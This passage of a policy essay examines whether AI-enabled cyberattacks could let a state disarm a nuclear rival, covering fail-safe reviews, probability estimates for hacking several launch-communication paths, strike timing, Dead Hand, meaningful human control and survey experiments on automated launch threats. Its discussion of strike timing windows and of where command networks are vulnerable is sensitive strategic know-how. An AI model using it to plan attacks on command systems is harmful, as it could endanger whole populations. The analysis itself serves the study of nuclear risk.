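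The NCSC's framework for automated defence can help decide which actions an AI should take by itself. Its criteria are an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An AI might reasonably refuse a connection from one maintenance laptop by itself, because the effect is limited and easy to reverse. It probably should not change how a relay passes on messages by itself, because that could affect a whole force, and operators might not discover a mistake until they needed the relay.

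More ambitiously, Chismon wants research into whether AI could examine a finished program and show conclusively every network connection it could make. If so, engineers could block all other connections without risk of breaking anything. This would suit old nuclear equipment unusually well, because it would protect programs that nobody can safely rewrite. It would also replace ongoing AI judgements with a fixed rule that people can check. Chismon says the general problem of safe automated defence is unsolved, and he tells organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means in the meantime.

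### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, urges every nuclear-armed state to conduct a fail-safe review of its whole system. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written by Isabelle Williams in September 2026, defines this as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. As well as the code errors that a software search looks for, a fail-safe review can cover whether officers would believe a false warning, whether a contractor has too much access, and what happens when two sound components interact badly.

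Williams argues that AI calls for a new kind of review. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. None of these assumptions is safe for an AI model whose behaviour its developers cannot fully predict. AI is also entering areas outside the command network, such as intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, and can affect what leaders believe in a crisis. She adds that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, so a useful review team would need both groups.

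By this definition, the reviews mainly protect the "never" half of the always/never requirement, because they would look for ways a forged order or a false warning could lead to a launch. A state worried that an enemy could block its retaliation would have to extend the review to the "always" half. Reviewers would then have to judge trade-offs between the two halves, such as a safeguard against false orders that also makes a real order easier to block.

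A review team that reports every few years may assess defences against AI systems that attackers replaced long ago. Using AI to search the code for flaws regularly between reviews could partly make up for this, and the reviewers could check whether anyone acts on the results. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because few people outside a nuclear establishment have the clearances to inspect it.

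## Why an attacker would need near certainty

Premise 4 is that an attacker who finds a flaw the owner's engineers have missed could be confident enough to rely on it. The confidence required is unusually high. A thief who tries a stolen password loses little if it fails, but a government that launches a first strike because it wrongly believes it has disabled the other side's command network could lose its largest cities the same day.

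In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) doubt that AI will give anyone the near certainty an attacker would need. They accept that many parts of nuclear command systems are already vulnerable and that modernization may make them more so, but they think AI is unlikely to let a state knock out a whole system at once. Some of their reasons concern bombing. For example, some command bunkers lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock. They also argue that hackers would have to get into several separate networks, stay there undetected, and use malware they could not test on its real target. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy nevertheless called cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest to assess.

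### Several networks, and the flaws they share

Winter-Levy expects states to protect their command systems with networks that run on different frequencies and different software, to the extent that they use digital technology at all. The earlier example of a network with 20 flaws, in which the attacker had a 64 percent chance of a usable opening, helps to show what this is worth. Now suppose that a launch order can travel by four such paths and the attacker has to cut all of them. If the paths are independent, the chance that all four have an opening is

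0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 17 percent

Real paths are rarely independent, because they may share an operating system, an encryption chip or a maintenance tool. Let s be the chance of a usable flaw in the shared code, and r the chance of one in the code that is unique to a given path. The chance that the attacker can open all four paths is then

s + (1 − s) × r⁴

The table keeps 20 flaws on every path and changes only how many of them the four paths have in common.

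| Flaws in shared code, out of 20 | Chance of an opening in all four paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 64% |

When half the flaws are in shared code, the defender loses about half the benefit of having four paths, and adding more paths of the same kind hardly helps. A fifth path would reduce the 42 percent only to 41, whereas it would reduce the 17 percent in the top row to 11. Replacing some of the shared code would help more.

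The calculation overstates the attacker's chances by treating a usable flaw as a severed link. A real attacker would have to reach the flaw, control the machine and cut all four paths within the same few minutes. But the calculation also assumes that the attacker must hack every path, which isn't necessary. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the American navy reaches its submerged submarines by very low frequency radio, and that the large transmitters on land are easy targets for a nuclear strike. The aircraft that would replace them have not flown continuous patrols since 1991, and their signal is about a tenth as strong, so an enemy might jam it. An attacker with missiles and jammers might therefore need to hack only one or two paths. Pimpale thinks silos are much harder to cut off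 because burying extra cables is cheap. He concludes that attacks on communications alone are unlikely to eliminate a prepared state's ability to retaliate.

The 17 percent also measures how often an opening exists, not how confident the attacker is. An attacker who has searched all four paths and found a way into each knows the openings exist, so its confidence depends on whether the access will last and whether the malware will work.

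### Access that must last, and an attack nobody can test

An attacker who wants to use its access in a crisis has to get in years before and stay undetected. Winter-Levy says anything that looks like a cyberattack on nuclear command could set off an escalation, since the victim may take it for the start of a first strike. Pimpale adds that a defender who detects the intrusion could repair the flaw and might raise its alert level. Mobile launchers in Russia or China would then leave their garrisons, where they are easy to destroy, so a detected intrusion can make the victim harder to disarm than before.

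Testing is the bigger problem. The attacker cannot trigger its malware on the live network, because that too might look like the start of a war, so it has to practise on a virtual or physical model of the target. The model can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a system that its owner keeps secret. Stolen designs would improve it, and AI could probably help to build it, but neither would reveal that a technician replaced a circuit card last month. The attacker might also cause a brief fault on one link and hope that the operators blame the hardware, as they rightly did in Wyoming in 2010. That would show whether the link fails on an ordinary day, but not how crews would improvise if several links failed during an attack.

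To be 99 percent sure that four independent pieces of malware will all work, the attacker needs each to be about 99.75 percent reliable, or one failure in 400 attempts. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, establishing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,200 trials without a failure, and the attacker can't run any of them on the real target. If each piece is 95 percent reliable, which would be excellent for untested software, all four work only 81 percent of the time, so there is about a one in five chance that some path stays open.

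Thousands of successful runs on the model could make these odds look better than they are. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program trained on oblique views of a single missile. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right 25 percent of the time, although its own estimate was 90 percent. The paper also describes how Iraqi missiles confused the Patriot missile defence system in the 1991 Gulf War by breaking up as they fell. Patriot needed eleven software changes before it could cope, and a state in a nuclear war would not have time to make even one. Both failures came from conditions the designers had not foreseen, and an attacker should expect to meet such conditions inside a secret network.

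This is reassuring only if attackers recognise how little they know, because misplaced confidence would satisfy premise 4 just as well.

### Retaliation without an order from the top

An attacker who did cut every communications path might still face retaliation. Lalwani gives the example of Britain, whose submarine commanders have procedures for judging whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. If they conclude that it has, they open a letter of last resort, which the prime minister wrote in advance and which may tell them to launch. Because the letter is already on board, hacking the communications network cannot stop that order.

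A prime minister's letter might tell the crew not to fire, but the letters are secret, so the attacker has to allow for an order to retaliate. It could try to deceive the crew by faking ordinary messages from home, but it would have to keep this up for as long as the submarine stayed at sea, which can be months.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the national leadership had been destroyed. According to Pimpale, it only passed launch authority to people in a bunker, who would decide whether to launch. He cites an interview with a retired Soviet general, Danilevich, who said that planners briefly considered a fully automatic system but thought the risk of accidental war was too great. Pimpale says the system is reportedly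 still active in Russia.

If Perimeter is automatic, a hacker might deceive its sensors and software, whereas officers in a bunker could at least ask whether the evidence made sense. Either way, an attacker who only cuts off the leadership imitates one of the conditions Perimeter was built for. The system makes blocked retaliation less likely, but it somewhat weakens the "never" half of the always/never requirement.

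Pimpale guesses that a transfer of authority under these arrangements would take 5 to 15 minutes, because officers must first confirm that the leaders are gone. Silo-based missiles might not survive the wait, but submarines would. The argument also applies unequally across countries, since neither the United States nor China has disclosed a comparable system. Earlier American presidents did, however, delegate some nuclear authority to military commanders.

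### Buying time for other weapons

Permanently preventing a nuclear power from retaliating looks so difficult that Winter-Levy suggests thinking of cyberattack as a way to delay its response. That delay might give the attacker long enough to find and destroy the victim's weapons.

An attacker targeting silos would need to cause only a short delay. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an American president who wants to save all the land-based missiles has to order their launch at least nine minutes before the enemy's warheads arrive. In a strike from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the silos around Minot, North Dakota, the president would have about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed an ordinary ballistic attack. A hypersonic glide vehicle flies lower and so appears on radar later, which would leave about two minutes. An intrusion that held up the radar data or the emergency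 conference for a quarter of an hour would use up either margin, and the silos would be destroyed even if engineers had everything working again within the hour.

Pimpale's plan for a first strike gives cyberattack this kind of supporting role, so the attacker can be less certain that its malware will work. Missiles launched on low trajectories from submarines near the coast could reach even the most inland targets in about ten minutes, and he cites an estimate that Russian leaders would need at least 15 to understand the warning and respond. The plan relies mainly on the speed of the missiles, and hacking widens the gap by slowing the response. He thinks AI could help more directly with hacking than with any other way of slowing the victim's launch, but that hacking's success is "the hardest to guarantee". In a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale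 (2026) writes that an outright hack of warning systems is unlikely, and that flaws found by AI would more plausibly be used to confuse, delay or sow doubt.

A delay helps an attacker only against weapons it can find, and AI might help find them too. Commercial firms now build small radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night, for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface continuously, with machine learning picking out missile launchers from the images. But a launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight, so they estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to one road, and several dozen if it can leave the road. Submarines are even harder to target. Pimpale expects satellites to detect their wakes by radar and the vessels themselves by laser, with underwater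 drones to follow them. Fetter and Sankaran reply that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, and that a radar with fine enough resolution to see a faster one's wake is useful only if the submarine's rough location is already known. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the plan.

### How many surviving weapons are enough to deter

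The need for near certainty depends partly on how much retaliation an attacker could accept. Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academic specialists hold the view associated with mutual assured destruction, that any substantial surviving force deters attack. If 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons got through, they would still devastate the United States, so destroying the other 90 percent would achieve nothing worthwhile. The rival view, damage limitation, has long been American policy. It calls for destroying as much of an enemy's nuclear force as possible to reduce the harm of its retaliation. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and they argue that a state that can limit the damage makes more credible threats.

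The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, made the case for the second view with an example. A country that could destroy 295 of a rival's 300 missiles with reasonable confidence would face a very different decision from one facing all 300. Missile defence increases the difference. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each about 55 percent likely to hit. Against five warheads, the defender could fire eight interceptors at each. If every shot succeeds or fails independently and the enemy uses no decoys, the chance of stopping all five is about 99 percent. Against 22 warheads, with two interceptors each, the chance of stopping them all falls below 1 percent, and four or five would probably get through. Real missiles carry decoys, and some carry several warheads, so the 99 percent figure is far too optimistic. The comparison still shows why planners concerned with damage limitation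 care so much about the last few weapons.

But an average of five surviving missiles is misleading, because a cyberattack can fail completely. Suppose a first strike depends on malware to delay the victim's response, and the malware works nine times out of ten. Five missiles survive when it works, but when it fails, the victim launches 200 before the strike lands. A leader willing to lose a few cities would also have to accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the country. Damage limitation lowers the number of weapons the attacker must destroy, but it hardly lowers the reliability the attacker needs from the hacking, because one failure can release most of the force at once.

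An attacker may not need near certainty if its leader believes that nuclear war is about to start anyway. That leader compares a first strike with being struck first, rather than with peace, so even unreliable malware might seem worth using. Fetter and Sankaran make a similar point about satellites. They argue that if both sides thought war was imminent, the ability to see a rival preparing to disperse its forces could create an incentive to strike before they dispersed. Premise 4 is therefore much easier to satisfy in a severe crisis than in calm times. The political reply covers how leaders would treat such odds.

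### Windows of vulnerability

The obstacles described so far depend on the defender keeping up, and Winter-Levy accepts that a window of vulnerability could open if it does not. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, for example, the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but according to Winter-Levy, the US advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

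AI might open a much wider window for an attacker if its abilities jumped from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, or if one country gained a large lead. In the four-path calculation, a new model that raised the chance of an opening in each path from 64 to 95 percent would raise the chance of openings in all four from 17 to 81 percent, even if the paths shared no code. The defender's engineers might need a year to certify the repairs. The same model might also build better simulations from stolen files, which would reduce the testing obstacle but could not remove it.

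The victim might not know the window had opened. Winter-Levy points out that a rival that suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence it already collects would leave no visible trace, whereas ocean sensors and missile defences are hard to hide. Newly discovered software flaws are just as invisible. Others share Pimpale's concern about such sudden advantages. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* attributes to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang the idea that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create windows for a disarming preventive strike.

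The need for secrecy limits how an attacker can use its lead. Pimpale distinguishes a covert build-up that ends in a surprise strike from a public one that might persuade the weaker state to give in without a war. A surprise strike leaves the victim no time to respond but requires a nuclear attack, with all its risks. A public threat is safer but gives the victim time to prepare. Such a threat is barely possible with hacking, because details specific enough to make it believable would reveal where the victim should look.

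Pimpale's own case for a dangerous window rests mainly on manufacturing. He expects AI to be able to automate much of the design and production of military hardware by the mid-2030s, and to cut its cost about tenfold. A leading state could then afford satellites to watch the oceans and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build all this. Missile defence is crucial to his argument because it would stop weapons that a first strike missed, which would reduce the need for near certainty. He describes this as a change in the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million, and the cost of the interceptor that stops it falls from $10 million to $100,000.

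That fall is a hundredfold, however, and a tenfold saving would only make the two prices equal. His evidence from two American rocket companies suggests that even a tenfold saving would be difficult. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, a two- to threefold saving. The rest would have to come from factories and suppliers. Pimpale does expect savings there, citing a navigation device for satellites that sells for over $100,000 but contains parts worth perhaps a few thousand. But he describes his analysis as qualitative, and it covers only technical feasibility.

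Winter-Levy doubts that armed forces could use a breakthrough as fast as it arrived, because they would still have to test it, change their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the target. He does not claim to know how long this would take, and he and Lalwani want governments to take very fast AI progress seriously even if it is unlikely. Defenders can also respond quickly and cheaply by sending launchers out of their garrisons, building decoys or making the launchers drive faster. None of these responses requires AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale answers that the leading state could counter each response faster than its rival could devise the next. Much of the disagreement is about whether low-tech countermeasures stay cheap. The Cold War evidence on submarines fits either view, since the Soviet Union took decades to adapt but never lost its deterrent.

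### Deception and the limits of computation

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI may help hiders more than seekers. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection were winning out over the old American hope of seeing everything on the battlefield. Geist developed the idea in a 2023 book. According to *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of the book by Karadeniz (2025), he thinks that states will keep avoiding detection through mobility, ambiguity and complicated surroundings, and that complete awareness is unreachable. He calls AI systems that add to the confusion "fog-of-war machines".

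Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce false radio transmissions that are hard to distinguish from real ones, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each authentic one. A hundred launchers with a hundred convincing decoys each would present some 10,000 targets, more than the number of warheads any country has. A weaker state might also fool an AI system it has never seen. Researchers have found that images altered to deceive one machine-learning program often deceive others, so the weaker state could practise on a substitute. However, Fetter and Sankaran report that neither attackers nor defenders of such programs have found a method that always works.

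According to Winter-Levy, Geist also argues that some of the problems in a disarming strike may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. A problem is intractable when the work grows so quickly with its size that more computing power barely helps. For example, 300 objects that could each be a launcher or a decoy allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, and no computer could check them all. But an attacker might avoid that search by examining the objects one by one, or by bribing someone who knows which are real. Hard computational limits, where they apply, would survive even the sudden jump in AI ability that makes the other obstacles doubtful, but they would do little to limit what spies can steal.

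Geist's argument is more reassuring about mobile launchers and submarines than about networks. The defender hides on land and at sea, but inside a network the intruder hides, and AI that helps a launcher pass for a lorry might equally help malware pass for routine traffic. The defender can still use deception by building a honeypot, a false network that looks like part of the launch system and records what an intruder does there. An attacker who had broken into all four paths would then have to consider whether all four were real, and could not find out by switching one off.

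## The political reply: deterrence holds while humans decide

According to the political reply, deterrence depends on what leaders believe and how much risk they will accept, so even excellent malware achieves nothing until a leader decides to gamble on it. Leaders have seldom wanted to gamble with nuclear war, even when their side was much stronger. On this view, a lead in AI-enabled hacking will not become political dominance as long as accountable humans make the decisions. Different writers supply different parts of this argument, and some of them would reject the rest.

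### The balance of resolve

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy traced the basic idea to theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. He said that once both sides have nuclear weapons, disputes depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of nuclear war.

Carrying out a nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate would be suicidal, so it is not obvious why anyone would believe the threat. Schelling's answer was that a leader can raise the danger of war without choosing war. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) repeats his example of two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in.

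A simple calculation helps to locate a cyber advantage in this contest. Let V be what a leader loses by backing down, C the cost of a nuclear war in the same units, and p the risk of war. Standing firm costs pC on average, so the leader does better by standing firm as long as

p < V / C

Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war would cost each side 100. A state defending its own territory would lose 10 by backing down, so it accepts a risk of up to 10 percent. Its challenger would lose only 2 and accepts up to 2 percent, so the challenger should give way first, even if it is far richer. Now suppose the challenger has malware that would block all retaliation with probability h. Its expected cost of war falls to (1 − h)C, and the highest risk it will accept rises to

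V / ((1 − h)C)

If the malware works half the time, the limit rises from 2 to 4 percent, still well below the defender's. It reaches 10 percent only when the malware works 80 percent of the time. The political reply is therefore convincing against unreliable malware, but a reliable enough attack would change the balance of resolve. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, similarly argues that a state with nuclear superiority runs greater risks because it expects to suffer less in a war. Schwartz and Horowitz note that other researchers dispute the evidence.

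A real leader would not know h. Lalwani asked the interviewer to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Would the president accept that, or wonder whether the system was foolproof? Such doubts keep a leader from gambling on a first strike, and they are the strongest part of the political reply.

But Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not accept all of this reply. They treat whether a disarming capability would lead to dominance as a separate question, and Winter-Levy said that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state could become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and coerce others.

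### Restraint under the American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and it did not use that position to force the Soviet Union to submit. Moscow tightened its control of Eastern Europe in those years and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because American leaders may have held back partly for lack of a decisive advantage. Their early stockpile was small, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by advancing into Western Europe.

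Later cases also suggest that a nuclear advantage is hard to use. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although its opponent had none. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied nuclear threats using statistics and case histories, and found little evidence that the weapons help with anything beyond self-defence. They concluded that hardly anyone believes a threat to launch a nuclear attack for offensive purposes.

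*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a shorter article by the same researchers, argues that nuclear threats usually lack credibility because states fear retaliation and because using nuclear weapons carries a stigma. A cyberattack that disarmed a rival would remove the fear of retaliation and leave only the stigma. The American nuclear monopoly and the Vietnam War are evidence mainly about the stigma and its political costs. They are a reason to doubt that a state able to disarm a rival would do so casually, but nobody knows whether the stigma would restrain a leader who thought nuclear war was about to begin.

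Leaders have also tried nuclear blackmail. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the United States in the Taiwan Strait Crisis and Pakistan in its 1999 Kargil War with India. When Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran war games, many players who could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command network did so. Players face no real consequences, but the result is a reason not to assume that leaders would leave such a flaw alone.

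### Three tests of meaningful human control

The political reply depends on meaningful human control, which requires a human to make the decision with enough time and information. Three cases illustrate how demanding this is.

In the first case, a leader approves what a machine recommends. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a warning system with no people in it that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. There is technically a human in the loop, but the leader knows only what the system provides. People also tend to defer too readily to computers (automation bias).

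Lin cites the American false alarm of November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working warning computer. He thinks an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic tape contains what the sensors would report in a real attack. Only someone who looked beyond the sensor data could tell the difference. A leader who approves a recommendation therefore has meaningful control only if someone can check it against information from other sources and the leader could realistically refuse.

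In the second case, a leader has six minutes. That is enough time to hear the warning, ask whether the satellites and radars agree, and pick from a list of prepared options, but not to invent a new one. One of the 32 experts interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) observed that leaders may not know how to adjust the prepared options, and that an adversary might predict which ones they would choose.

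Six minutes may be enough for a leader who can safely wait, but one who would lose most of the arsenal by waiting is under so much pressure that the deadline largely determines the decision.

Some leaders would have far less time. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at targets that included an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), argues that this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI. No leader can deliberate in 45 seconds, so any human control would have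 to come from rules that people wrote beforehand or from a decision to absorb the first strike.

In the third case, a leader has an hour, good advisers and no machine making recommendations, but an intruder has falsified the sensor data. The leader decides freely and may reason well, but the decision is still wrong. The leader does not have meaningful control, because they lack the necessary information. An inspector who checked only who gave the order would find no problem.

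People do sometimes catch false warnings. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report an attack. But that warning came from a malfunction, whereas someone forging a warning would try to remove whatever might make an officer suspicious. Meaningful control therefore depends partly on secure sensors and networks, so in this case the political reply succeeds only if the technical reply does too.

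### Lin's five principles

Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" to "human in the loop", even though nobody has defined them precisely, because they make people ask what the human is supposed to do. He offers policymakers five principles:

1. Humans remain the most important element in nuclear command and control.
2. The risks and benefits of AI depend on the rest of a country's nuclear posture, including its forces and doctrine.
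3. Countries are unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on AI in nuclear forces, because nobody could verify them.
4. Each country can reduce the risks of the AI that it uses in its own nuclear forces.
5. AI could strengthen human control in some settings, for example by helping to screen people who have access to nuclear weapons.

The second principle explains why six minutes can be enough for one country and far too little for another. In Lin's example, a country that gave up its silo-based missiles would have less to fear from a false warning, because it would have no missiles it needed to launch before an attack landed.

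For the fourth principle, Lin lists conditions that make an application less risky. Mistakes should have small consequences, businesses should already be doing something similar, and people should have time to review the output. There should also be a clear right answer to check the output against, the rest of the system should work without the AI, and something should limit the damage if the AI fails. A program that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions, but one that judges whether an attack is under way fails most of them. A mistake could start a war, no business does anything similar, officers have only minutes to review the result, and the right answer may not be clear until warheads explode. The rest of the system could still work without the AI if officers kept access to the original satellite and radar data.

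### What governments have promised

Su and colleagues found broad agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little agreement on what that means. States have not shared clear definitions of "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control", and their public positions vary a good deal.

| State | Public position on human control of nuclear use |
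|---|---|
| United States | The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Human control and involvement in all critical actions, in a 2022 paper with Britain and the United States |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a 2024 statement with the United States |
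| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 international blueprint that includes human control and involvement |
| Russia | No clear official position, though the commander of its land-based missile forces called replacing a human "currently impractical" |
| India, Israel, North Korea | No clear official position |

Russia has also objected to the notion of "meaningful" control, which it called inappropriate in United Nations discussions about autonomous conventional weapons. Some countries without nuclear weapons object to a promise of human control because their officials worry that it might seem to legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because of such objections, the United States dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support.

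Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the joint statement in November 2024, when they met in Lima. Two former American officials described its origins in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested in 2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and he thinks the promise got into the 2022 review almost because they had more pressing concerns. The United States then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the National Security Council's senior arms control official, considered it a win that both governments published the same sentence, but added, "I wouldn't call it an agreement."

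The commitment to human control remained informal well into 2026. In October 2025, Su and colleagues wrote that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had broadly accepted the principle as an implicit norm, but had made no formal high-level declaration. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp called progress among nuclear-armed states modest and the 2024 statement "a valuable first step". Two months later, Schwartz and Horowitz proposed a legally binding ban on automated launch, which countries would also write into their own laws. They accept that the ban might be impossible to verify, but think a government would face greater consequences for breaking a formal promise than an informal one. Lin is more doubtful about such agreements because software is harder to inspect than missile silos, which satellites can count. An inspector cannot tell what a computer does without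 seeing the code it is running, and a government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

The American promise of 2022 is also broader than the joint statement, which covers only the decision itself. It includes actions that inform a president's decision. This matters for hacking, because false data would reach a leader through those actions. Lin notes that even the broader promises leave unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data. McGuire interprets the restriction narrowly. He thinks AI will be hugely beneficial in early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

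McGuire also limits the principle to the first use of nuclear weapons. After that, he said, "all bets are off", and AI might make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. But deterrence depends on retaliation, which comes after an attack, so on this view human control may be least certain at that stage.

### What a human decision can protect

Requiring a human decision mainly protects the "never" half of the always/never requirement. If no weapon can launch without a person's order, a software fault or an intruder cannot start a war directly. The intruder would have to deceive a leader or forge an order well enough to fool the crews. This rule also guards against a machine that its owner has allowed to launch by itself.

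Keeping the launch decision with humans does much more to prevent an unauthorized launch than to ensure that an authorized one always goes ahead. A president with sole authority to launch can still make the decision when cut off from the submarines, but cannot carry it out. Requiring a human order may even help an attacker, because it makes launch depend on a communications link that the attacker can cut. Britain's letters of last resort reduce this problem, but the prime minister writes them in advance and cannot take account of later events.

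A human may spot a forged warning that a program would accept, but a forgery may also succeed by exploiting human fears. A government could therefore keep every promise in the table above and still lose its ability to retaliate, or start a war by mistake.

### Attacks on what leaders know

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2025 study reports a discussion in which members of its advisory group on science and technology worried that keeping a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach", because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. The study does not present this concern or the interviewees' views as a consensus.

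Several interviewees feared that an adversary could attack a president's whole information environment, including social media, news reports, sensors and supporting organisations. According to Shaw and colleagues, false information could lead a president to retaliate against an attack that had not happened, disbelieve reports of a real one, or doubt that American or allied forces were ready, reliable or loyal. Such doubt is especially relevant to deterrence because it could discourage retaliation even if every weapon and communications link still worked.

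An attacker could mislead a leader without breaking into a nuclear system, for example by sending faked audio or video of a trusted person over an ordinary phone. AI could also mislead a leader without any attacker. One interviewee warned that a language model can instantly produce detailed, polished briefings, which might lead a president to assume that staff had thought hard about them. A president who has never practised a nuclear decision may be especially likely to rely on such briefings.

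An adversary could also target the people below the president. Phones and apps collect data on the officers who run nuclear forces, and AI could help an adversary use it to sort them into groups and send each group messages that distract, frighten or manipulate them. Shaw and colleagues point out that existing screening programmes look for staff with poor judgement or something to hide, and assume that these weaknesses do not depend on what an adversary does. Lin hopes that AI could improve these programmes by continuously flagging worrying information for a person to review. Both could be right, but continuous screening would also gather sensitive personal data in one place, where an intruder might find it.

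The interviews are evidence of what specialists worry about, but they do not establish that any of these methods would work on a president. A faked video call would have to contradict the official emergency conference without raising suspicion. Making leaders hesitate would probably be easier than persuading them to launch, since conflicting reports give them a good reason to wait.

### Whether deterrence needs a human

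Deterrence could probably survive without human control over retaliation, since an attacker would face much the same threat whether a person or a program gave the order. A program might even be more frightening, because a president who survived a devastating first strike would gain little by killing millions of people in return, and an attacker might hope that the president would refuse. Lin argues that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in nuclear decisions, and that people with no genuine fear of nuclear war are probably not the best ones to make them. Those qualities make accidental war less likely but also make retaliation less certain.

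Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based automated response system because new weapons leave leaders too little time to react. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automating nuclear use and report that very few scholars support it, but they wanted to know whether automation would make a threat more persuasive.

Human control matters more in two other places, because an attacker's leader can doubt a promise that malware will work, and a defender's leader can doubt a warning of attack. The political reply is therefore a strong argument for keeping humans in charge of starting a war, but a weaker argument that the threat of retaliation depends on them.

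### The experiment on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. In each, participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read one or both of two stronger threats. In one, Putin said Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored this warning. The other was the same, except that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the order was real and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

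The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, each of whom read only one of the two stronger versions. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. For this one, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the difference between the versions. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament, who read both stronger versions in random order.

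The public took the explicit threat much more seriously than the vague one. In the first experiment, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after the vague threat, compared with 56 percent after the explicit one. Support for crossing the line was 54 percent after the vague threat and 45 percent after the explicit one.

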